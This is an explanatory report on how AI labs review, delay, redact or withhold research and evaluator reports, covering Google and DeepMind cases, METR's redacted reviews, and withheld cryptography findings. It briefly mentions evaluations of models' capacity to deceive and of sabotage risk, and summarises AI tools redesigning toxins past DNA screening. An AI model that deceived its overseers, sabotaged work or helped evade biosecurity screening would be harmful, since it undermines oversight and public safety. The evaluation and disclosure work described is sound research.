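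The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT. According to ITdaily, DeepMind wanted to avoid seeming "hostile". DeepMind responded by pointing to its disclosure policy. Under such policies, researchers generally tell the affected company about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. The public evidence doesn't show whether DeepMind only delayed the paper for safety reasons, as part of an ordinary disclosure process, or blocked it for reputational reasons, to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

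Summaries have also made this case look bigger than it was. The original report described one paper, but ITdaily refers to blocked "publications" about other companies' systems, and Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* refers to "research" that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A researcher counting papers from these summaries could easily count several.

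According to ITdaily, DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said that it still shared a great deal of research and was balancing its commitment to research against its strategic and competitive interests. Seven sources and a partial admission are good evidence that the restrictions exist and that competition is a reason for them, but weaker evidence of how often DeepMind applies them. One scientist called being unable to publish "a career killer", and some gave it as a direct reason for leaving. People who left over the rules are probably more willing than most to talk to a journalist, and they will best remember the papers they could not publish.

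An embargo can delay a paper's conference publication by more than the six months it lasts. Suppose a DeepMind team had finished a paper on 6 May 2026, the deadline for that year's NeurIPS conference, and an embargo had begun the same day. The team could not have posted the preprint until 6 November, six weeks after NeurIPS told other authors whether it had accepted their papers. If the embargo also covered conference submissions, the team would have had to find a later conference or wait for NeurIPS 2027. Another group might have published the same idea by then. A tally of blocked and altered papers would not have included this paper, because it would have been published unchanged.

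### Reports by outside evaluators

Labs also review reports by the outside evaluators who test their models. These evaluators often work before a model's release and usually need the company's permission to access it. OpenAI says it has supported such testing since GPT-4. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it arranged assessments of the model's ability to work independently for long periods, deceive, help plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks.

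Readers often learn of evaluators' findings from the company. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports these findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides which findings qualify, so an evaluator that can't publish independently has little recourse if the company thinks a finding is irrelevant.

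METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published its own report on GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed it first, which METR disclosed in a note on its independence. When readers on an online forum asked about the cuts, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist";
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem;
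- some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August.

So at least one evaluator has stated what it removed. Sato said that the cuts had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can't verify that, and another researcher might interpret the extracts from a model's reasoning differently. But the list shows that METR did not remove a result, which is more than outsiders know about most of the Google papers. Sato defended OpenAI's review only as reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. The same review would be harder to defend if a regulator were relying on the report.

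METR used a different method with Anthropic in early 2026, when it assessed documents describing the risks of Anthropic's own models and saw the passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Reviewing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a version with five passages that are missing from the public one and answered more than two dozen questions. The public still can't read those passages, but it now has an outside evaluator's view, as well as Anthropic's, on whether there was a good reason to remove them.

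### The 2026 negotiations over what evaluators may publish

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to let evaluators work inside their offices. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. These promises were hard to reconcile with a Reuters report on 13 October, which cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were privately seeking control over publication.

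To keep evaluators from taking secrets to rivals, the companies discussed having employees watch them work and barring anyone based at one lab from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, said a harder problem is that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an outsider needs to judge how dangerous a model is. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it, but could also explain why the model deceives its users. A rule that lets the company remove only trade secrets doesn't resolve such a case, because the two sides would still disagree about whether the passage is a trade secret.

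*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. The sources said that the two labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though one source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. The first evaluator it had chosen to work inside the company was Faculty, which Accenture owns. If Faculty counted as new, Amodei's promise did not yet fully apply to the evaluator most likely to test it.

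OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators are allowed to say when it has made large cuts. Readers would then know if a chapter was missing, but possibly not if a single number was. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the labs' consent. Those terms are far more generous to evaluators than anything either company described.

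Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters report, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff would get access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced its own terms in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Since METR works with both companies, a ban on serving two labs at once could apply only to individual staff.

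These terms give evaluators more freedom than the employees in the earlier cases had. Chatterjee needed Google's approval to publish, whereas Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. Much still depends on how the companies interpret "narrow" and "confidential". A delay could also matter more for an evaluation than for most papers, because a warning about a model is most useful before its public release, and even a short postponement could push the warning past that date.

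### The reported cases

| Date | Paper, report or policy | Outcome | Main evidence | Company's explanation | Is the cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Stronger Baselines" (Google) | Blocked, then leaked | Google's confirmation; court filings from both sides | Below its scientific standards | No; poor quality and reputation are both plausible |
| 2023 | Hold on new research (Google) | Delayed; number unknown | Washington Post report of Dean's remarks to staff | OpenAI was learning from its papers | Yes, commercial, for the policy as a whole |
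| 2025 | Embargo on "strategic" papers (DeepMind) | Delayed by six months; number unknown | Seven current and former scientists | Balancing research with competitive interests | Largely; commercial |
| 2025 | Paper on a ChatGPT weakness (DeepMind) | Reportedly blocked | Financial Times report | Pointed to its disclosure policy | No |
| 2025 | METR's report on GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Altered by redaction | List of cuts from Sato | None reported | Not stated; confidentiality is likely |
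| 2026 | Anthropic's report on automated research risks | Altered; five passages removed | METR, which read the passages | Not described in METR's list of evidence | Not from the number of cuts alone |

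## How often has fear of misuse held back an AI paper?

Only a few cases are public, and no company is known to have permanently withheld a finished paper for fear of misuse. The closest case is DeepMind's unpublished paper on a weakness in ChatGPT, but the motive for withholding it is unclear. In the other cases, researchers delayed publication, restricted access to part of their work, or chose not to write up a finding as a paper. The most serious case came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and would not publish their methods.

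### AI-designed toxins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences that resemble known threats, such as the gene for a toxin. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI tools could redesign toxins to get past this screening, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. A protein-design tool can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, a bit like paraphrasing a sentence.

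Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a bioscientist on his team, tested the idea and found that the tools produced altered versions of proteins such as ricin that the screening software missed. They worked only on computers, so they did not show that the altered proteins would poison anyone. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that their team then developed patches with four DNA synthesis companies. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that synthesis companies around the world received the fix. The journal Science published the paper on 2 October 2025.

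In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz calls this a two-year confidential project. At most part of that time was delay, because the team also had to build and test the patches, which are much of what the paper reports. Microsoft also lists a preprint on the project's process, results and recommendations from December 2024, ten months before the Science paper, so outsiders could read about the problem after little more than a year. To measure the delay, we would need to know when the authors first had a paper ready to release.

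The Science paper also leaves out sensitive data and code, which are available only through tiered access. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, checks who is asking and why, and sets stricter conditions for the more dangerous material. This lets legitimate researchers get details that casual readers can't. A tally based on published papers would probably miss this restriction, because the article looks complete.

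Horvitz led the project and is one of Microsoft's most senior executives, so the secrecy was probably his own team's choice. It is therefore a doubtful example of company review, though fear of misuse clearly motivated it.

### Telling the people affected first

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) is an early example of responsible disclosure in AI. It showed that outsiders could recover part of a commercial model by sending it queries. The researchers told the affected companies before they published the paper.

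A case from 2026 has clearer dates, although it affected a design team rather than a company. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who it is communicating with. Its designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find signature methods that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a much faster attack, which cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

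Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with demonstration code, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. It posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers had about four to eight weeks' notice. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no users needed protection in the meantime.

Disclosure may not account for all of that wait. Anthropic published the HAWK paper together with an attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic may have held the HAWK paper as much to publish it with the AES attack as to wait for HAWK's designers.

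Anthropic also held back the details of several other attacks. One of them recovers the key of a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. It reaches only 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds of scrambling, so it does not threaten the version in use. Anthropic said it withheld the details because it still had work to do to understand the results. Someone sorting cases by subject alone would probably misclassify this one as a decision about hazard.

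Disclosing a flaw to the affected party normally ends in publication, so outsiders can roughly check a company's explanation for holding back a paper. If that party fixed the flaw a year ago and the paper still hasn't appeared, the company probably has another reason.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the methods are secure only if certain questions about the grid are hard to answer. Some systems use lattices with extra structure, which makes the systems more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit.

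Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. If the lattice has a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Cryptographers had expected far faster growth, so larger components add much less security than they had believed. But NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs.

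The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already hopelessly impractical. The other three papers strengthened the case for lattice systems that lack the extra structure.

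Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The two weeks before publication gave the cryptographers time to check the work and the government a chance to object. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said the papers were originally due on 25 November. According to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a second-hand and partly automated account of his remarks, Anthropic moved the date to 27 November because of Thanksgiving and later to 30 November. Even if all of this is right, the papers were only five days late, and Thanksgiving accounts for two of those days.

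Drake also said that the package sent to reviewers contained about 26 results. One paper can contain several results, so his figure is not evidence that Anthropic suppressed 22 of them. He described one substantial change before publication, in which Anthropic reduced its estimate of the number of operations the attack needs from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This made the finding look more threatening, the opposite of what the lawyers' edits at Google had done.

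Publishing may have carried some risk, because the panel expects other researchers to improve the attack and nobody knows whether the improvements will make it practical. Anthropic published anyway. The panel welcomed this kind of research and urged labs to share more, including which systems had resisted attack and how hard the labs had tried to break them.

### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

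Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

They published very little else. The statement confirms that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and urges everyone to move to the new standards, but it doesn't name the affected systems. The companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they had restricted access to the findings, with no date given for lifting the restrictions. The labs and the US government seem to have made these decisions together, since Anthropic and OpenAI mention "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

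It isn't known whether anyone at either company wrote a paper about the weaknesses and submitted it for review. If no one did, a strict count of blocked papers would leave out the most consequential case of withholding in the field.

The government went further than giving advice, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. The joint statement doesn't mention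 a pause.

Anthropic sent its lattice drafts to the government in November and published the papers two weeks later. If it did pause in October, the pause may have covered only new work, or only attacks on encryption now in use.

A pause in research is harder to count than a refusal because it leaves no paper to block. The NSA is also considering rules that would leave more of a record. Reuters' sources said it might require researchers to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to show it any significant code-breaking result first. An outside agency would then review some AI research before publication, and the US government could classify foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it.

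Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to claim these decisions because encryption matters so much to national security. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, since there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

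The disagreement is partly about how much time secrecy gives defenders. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, though the critical ones will move sooner. If the 90-day estimate holds for cryptography, a rival could find the same weaknesses before even these two well-informed companies have fully protected themselves. That is a good reason to warn people early, as the government did, but a weaker reason to publish the methods, because an attacker could use them immediately and most defenders don't need them to switch.

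### Secrecy by default at MIRI

At the companies discussed so far, researchers generally expect to publish unless someone objects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, adopted the opposite default in 2018. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Its *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy applied to its research overall.

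MIRI worried that its ideas might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. It also wanted to let its researchers follow an idea without stopping to ask whether it would be safe to publish.

This design makes a blocking rate almost meaningless. If MIRI's staff produced 100 results in a year, proposed releasing five and got permission for all five, the blocking rate would be zero, but 95 results would remain unpublished. Some of the 95 might be dangerous and others merely unfinished or dull, and because secrecy is the default, nobody has to record which are which.

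The harm done by the policy is hard to measure. It did not stop recruitment at first. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported three more research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But in December 2020 it announced that the research programme it had been keeping private had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The announcement doesn't show how much of the failure was due to secrecy and how much to the difficulty of the problem. Secrecy could well have contributed, because outsiders couldn't correct mistakes or build on partial results they never saw. They also can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from people who would have misused it.

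### Do few visible cases mean few decisions?

This short list may mean that labs rarely hold back papers for fear of misuse. Most AI papers would be of little use to a criminal, and Anthropic published a working attack on HAWK, with code. A lab willing to publish that presumably doesn't reject many papers as too dangerous.

The other reading is that most such decisions are never made public. When a lab blocks a dangerous paper, the public has no paper to find, and announcing the decision could show others where to look. The restricted cryptography findings are good evidence that this happens. VandeHei writes that the labs and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer and had kept it secret for months. In early November, a count of publicly known cases of withheld cryptography findings would have been zero, although at least two companies were withholding some.

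The secret eventually got out when the Guardian reported on 28 November that labs were holding significant cryptography findings, and rumours spread quickly that weekend. Other decisions to hold back work for fear of misuse may be less likely to leak. This secret involved three companies and at least two government bodies, and outside cryptographers were reviewing the lattice drafts at the same time, whereas a decision about a single paper might involve only its authors and a couple of managers.

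The motive for a review decision probably also affects whether it leaks. Many of the Google cases became public because researchers were angry about what the company had done to their work. A researcher who agrees that a finding is dangerous has much less reason to call a journalist. Press reports therefore probably cover a larger share of the commercial and reputational decisions than of the hazard-motivated ones, so we can't tell which kind is more common by counting reported cases.

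In each known case, somebody had a practical reason to tell outsiders about the problem, because outsiders could do something about it. DNA companies could install a patch, NIST could choose a different signature method, and the public can move to new encryption standards. Hidden cases may lack such a reason. If a lab found a new way to make a virus more dangerous and no defence existed, telling outsiders would not help them protect themselves, and we would probably never hear about the paper.

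Announcing a dangerous discovery can also be good for business, since it advertises how capable a company's models are. Critics complained in 2019 that GPT-2 was being promoted this way. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on 30 November 2026 amid rumours about encryption. But the company published the lattice papers late that day, and they were much less dramatic than the rumours, as Pearl noted in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (2026). Anthropic explained that its attack was impractical, which a company trying to drive up its share price would have had little reason to do.

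Publicity is an even weaker explanation for the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld. The NSA issued its own warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, and has no obvious reason to make either company look impressive. The weaknesses are therefore very probably real, although the companies may still have considered their image when describing them.

These cases show that a decision to hold back a paper can be made without the public seeing it. We can't estimate from them how many others there are, because cases mostly become public when outsiders have something to fix or too many people know about the decision for it to stay secret.

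## What do labs' own figures and publication counts show?

Google and Microsoft have published totals for their internal AI reviews for years. Google's totals mix research with products, and Microsoft's cover products and customer projects, so neither set can be used to work out how often the company blocks, delays or alters a paper. Publication counts leave out papers that never came out, and a lab's output can fall for many reasons besides review.

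### Google's review totals

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of ethical commitments, and began reviewing work against them. Six months later it had completed more than 100 reviews of "projects, products and deals", according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI*. Some of these reviews led Google to modify research on visual speech recognition (automated lip-reading). Google didn't say how many of the reviews concerned research or whether any paper changed as a result.

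According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Google had reviewed "hundreds of AI-related projects" since its 2019 update, and it described one paper among them. Early in 2020, researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley found five ways to attack software that detects deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. The Google researcher asked for advice on how to publish the findings. The reviewers worried that the paper would help people evade detectors, but decided that it would also help others build better ones. They approved the paper, and Google withheld the model the researchers had used.

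This is a rare case of a company describing a decision it made about a paper because of possible hazards. Google didn't say whether the authors had planned to release the model, so it's unclear whether the company altered the paper. Google also chose this example, which makes its reviewers look thoughtful.

Most Google papers probably never went through ethics review. Jeff Dean said in 2020 that every paper intended for an outside venue needed approval, and he cited more than 1,000 research projects in a year. The ethics reviewers handled only "hundreds" of projects, including products. The approval process that Timnit Gebru and Nicholas Carlini complained about was therefore probably separate, and Google's ethics totals would omit most decisions about papers.

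The later totals have the same problem. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) refers to "hundreds of ethics reviews across research and products" that year, and its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) refers to more than 500. Most of the 2023 reviews concerned putting generative AI models into products, so the increase is evidence of more launches, not stricter review. The totals also don't show how many projects were reviewed, because one project can have many reviews; LaMDA, an early conversational model, had eleven.

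Google has come close to publishing the outcomes of its reviews. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a Google post apparently from 2022, lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. It doesn't give the number of each, but Google wrote that most reviews end in approval for launch if the team applies the reviewers' suggestions. Conditional approval therefore seems to be the normal result, and refusal less common. But the statement comes from a passage about fairness advice to product teams, and suggesting that a team test a product on more kinds of people is very different from telling researchers to cut a paper's discussion of copyright.

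The 2022 post also mentions "thousands" of reviews since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the annual totals. Google said it more than doubled its reviews to reach the 2023 figure. If that figure was close to 500, the company did fewer than 250 reviews in 2022 and would have needed at least eight years at that pace to reach 2,000. Perhaps "thousands" includes informal consultations, or reviews by divisions such as Google Cloud. Using "thousands" as the denominator would give a much lower rate than using the sum of the annual totals.

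A count of reviews can also miss the most important decisions. After several reviews of text-to-speech projects, a council of senior executives decided that Google would not openly release any text-to-speech models, because people could misuse them. Teams that knew about this policy had no reason to ask for permission, so it could have prevented many releases that were never counted as refusals.

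The governance section of Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes reviews of model and application launches, including a Google DeepMind forum that approves model releases, but doesn't mention the approval of papers. Google does report that one team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 to test whether it could provoke Google's AI systems into harmful behaviour, but this figure doesn't include reviews of papers.

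### Microsoft's review totals

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives more precise figures. The company's Sensitive Uses programme has received more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. A project qualifies if its use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them, or restrict their human rights. One example is Copilot Health, which answers people's questions about their health. Nearly 30% of the year's cases were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers.

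Over the same twelve months, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The two totals may overlap, since a generative AI product can also qualify as a sensitive use. One example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings.

Microsoft gives much more detail about the subjects of its Sensitive Uses reviews than about their results. Nearly 70% of cases in 2023 concerned generative AI, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and DIGIT gives 77% for 2024. For the latest year, Microsoft breaks the cases down by technology and industry but not by decision. It does break down reports of flaws in its AI systems by decision. Of the more than 600 that became full cases in 2025, it classified 28% as "not a vulnerability".

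Even a complete list of product refusals would be a poor guide to how often labs block papers. Product reviewers mainly ask whether a launch would harm users or other people, while paper reviewers may also ask whether publication would harm the company. If a researcher finds that her employer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, product reviewers should welcome the finding because it helps them fix the chatbot, but the public relations team may want to keep it out of a paper.

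| Company and period | Published total | What the company counted | Papers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June to December 2018 | More than 100 | Reviews of projects, products and deals | Some research; number of papers unknown |
| Google, 2019 update to 2020 update | "Hundreds" | AI-related projects reviewed | At least one; total unknown |
| Google, 2022 | "Hundreds" | Ethics reviews of research and products | Unknown |
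| Google, 2023 | More than 500 | AI Principles reviews | Unknown; most reviews concerned products |
| Google, 2025 | More than 350 | Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from AI systems | No |
| Microsoft, 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 | Submissions to the Sensitive Uses programme | Unlikely |
| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | Reviews of generative AI products and features | Unlikely |

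### What labs say about their publication policies

In a January 2026 interview, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that because of commercial pressure some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). The remark fits earlier reports of DeepMind's six-month embargo, but Hassabis was describing a trend among companies. He didn't set out DeepMind's rules or say how many papers they had affected.

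People at other top labs usually told Albergotti that secrecy doesn't slow progress, because researchers change employers so often that the labs might as well publish. If they are right, blocking a paper for commercial reasons does little to keep its ideas from rivals, but it would still keep them from people who can't hire the lab's former staff, such as most university researchers.

No AI lab is known to have published full figures on how many papers its employees submit for review, how many it refuses and how long review takes. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced fairly specific publication terms for outside evaluators' reports, but those terms don't show how either company treats its own employees' papers.

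### Counting the papers that came out

Google's published paper totals don't form a consistent series. In its 2020 update, Google counted more than 200 papers and articles on AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security since the previous update. A year later, it reported more than 500 papers on responsible innovation since 2018. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists "300+" papers on AI responsibility and safety. A running total can't fall from 500 to 300, so Google must have changed either the definition or the period. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Google cut back sharply on this research.

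The 2021 update also gives a total for all subjects of more than 3,300 papers since 2018, or at least 800 a year. If all of them needed approval, as Dean's rule implies, Google's reviewers handled at least that many papers a year, plus any they refused.

Outside researchers count papers by looking up where the authors work. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, matched authors' institutions in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 260 million publications, to GRID, a database that labels organisations by type, such as company or university. They found that universities still produced the vast majority of AI papers, but papers with at least one company author received significantly more citations.

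The data behind those results end in July 2021, and Färber and Tampakis also describe earlier counts. Stanford University's AI Index for 2021 put the corporate share of peer-reviewed AI papers in the United States at 19.2%. Other teams looked only at major conferences and found that companies were becoming more prominent there. These figures all predate ChatGPT and come from a period when companies were expanding their published research. They provide a baseline for measuring a later decline but can't show whether one happened.

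Extending the series to 2026 would be awkward because the Microsoft Academic Graph and GRID have been discontinued. Researchers now use successors such as OpenAlex, and the switch comes shortly before Google's 2023 decision to share less research. A drop in Google's papers between 2021 and 2024 could therefore come partly from the new database recording affiliations differently. A researcher could check this by counting the same earlier years in the old and new databases and comparing the totals.

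Review can also distort a count based on affiliations. Gebru's paper appeared without any Google affiliation, so such a count would not credit it to Google. Conversely, Carlini's paper on training data would count as a Google paper in any dataset that requires just one company author, even though most of its authors worked elsewhere.

### Why output falls

Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, cites an estimate that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and Google. Any count for "DeepMind" that runs through 2023 compares two different organisations, because DeepMind merged with Google's Brain group that year. Adding Brain's earlier papers to DeepMind's would make the counts more comparable, as long as the dataset separates Brain from the rest of Google.

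DeepMind's staff was also changing. Sixteen former employees founded companies in the year before Smith wrote, up from seven the year before that, and some of those who stayed were moving toward product work. One scientist said he had left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research would continue amid the push for commercial results. A lab that stops such a project will publish fewer papers even if its reviewers approve everything they receive. Hassabis told Albergotti that companies now have to divide computing power between training models and running them for users, which may leave less for experiments.

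Researchers may also switch from conference papers to blog posts or technical reports on their company's website. Färber and Tampakis note that some databases mainly cover peer-reviewed journals, while AI researchers often prefer conferences and online archives. A company's output could stay the same but appear to fall in a database that doesn't cover its new outlets.

Suppose three labs each have 100 researchers who finish and publish two papers a year, 200 in total. The next year, each lab publishes 150:

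- At the first lab, ten researchers leave and 15 move to product work and stop writing papers. The other 75 finish 150 papers, and the reviewers approve them all.
- At the second, all 100 researchers stay and finish 200 papers, but the reviewers refuse 50.
- At the third, all 100 stay and finish 200 papers, but they expect trouble with 50 and never submit them.

Published papers alone can't distinguish these labs. Submission records would identify the second lab, which submitted 200 papers for review and published 150. They wouldn't distinguish the first from the third, because both submitted 150 papers and published all of them. To tell those two apart, an investigator would need to know how many people were still doing research and how many drafts they had finished.

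Even with good staffing data, adjusting DeepMind's output for its smaller staff could hide part of the effect of review, because review can itself cause departures, as some former DeepMind scientists said it had. The people Smith interviewed in 2023 mostly gave other reasons for the departures, such as the focus on products and the wish to work faster at a smaller company, so only some of the departures should be attributed to review.

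The timing of a decline in publications can help identify its cause. A fixed embargo causes a temporary dip, whereas continuing refusals or a permanently smaller staff would keep output down. If a lab finishes 20 papers a month and, from 1 January, holds each one for six months, it will publish nothing new until July and only 120 papers that year. The next year, it will publish 240 again. DeepMind's embargo reportedly covers only "strategic" papers on generative AI, so any dip should be concentrated there. But product work has probably also drawn most heavily on generative AI researchers, so an analyst would need to know when papers were finished as well as their subjects.

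Steady output isn't evidence that review has no effect. Each of the three altered papers in the original Reuters report adds one to a count of Google's papers, as it would have unaltered. A lab could soften every paper it released without changing its total. Detecting this would require comparing the drafts authors submitted for review with the published versions.

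## What do surveys of machine learning researchers measure?

Most large surveys of AI researchers have collected opinions or forecasts. No survey or interview study, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have asked AI researchers whether an employer blocked, delayed or changed one of their own papers. Such a survey could supply some of the information that labs' totals and publication counts leave out, because authors know what happened to their drafts.

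### Support for review in 2019

Zhang and colleagues' only question about pre-publication review was whether machine learning institutions should practise it. By review, the survey meant serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. In September and October 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) responded. Of those asked the question, 20% strongly agreed that institutions should practise such review, 39% somewhat agreed, 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% didn't know. Rounding or skipped answers presumably account for the other 2%.

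So 59% supported review and 33% opposed it. These figures don't measure how many respondents had been through review themselves. A Google researcher whose manager had just held up a paper and a doctoral student who had never needed permission to publish could both have chosen "somewhat agree". The review described in the survey was also milder than most company review, because people can discuss a paper without anyone having the power to refuse it.

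Academics were more likely to respond than other researchers. Universities rarely require professors to get approval before publishing, so many respondents had probably never faced the kind of review that companies run. The effect on the result is unclear. Academics may find review easier to support because it would burden them little, or they may care more about the freedom to publish.

Zhang and colleagues collected these answers in 2019, just before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, so they may not reflect researchers' current views. The best-known argument about withholding AI research at the time concerned the misuse of a model. Google's sensitive-topics review began the following June, and the commercial restrictions at Google and DeepMind came after ChatGPT. Researchers who once associated review with preventing disinformation might now associate it with protecting Gemini.

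### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey, which a team at University College London ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team collected the names of 165,226 authors from preprints posted since January 2020 and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, but the final dataset has 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or government, so fewer than 1,000 company researchers responded.

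The survey's published results on openness are about models. Most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source, a term the team deliberately left undefined. People's views on releasing models can differ from their views on publishing papers. For example, someone could want open-source models and have no objection to their employer vetting papers. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, but that concerns which research gets done, not whether companies publish it. The survey's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), highlights 13 findings, none of which is about limits on publishing.

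The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. In the categories closest to restricted publication, about 0.9% of answers (33 people) raised the norms or direction of AI research, and 0.6% mentioned a lack of clarity about how developers build or use models. These figures aren't evidence that companies rarely block papers, because a researcher whose company had blocked a paper might still worry more about disinformation or jobs.

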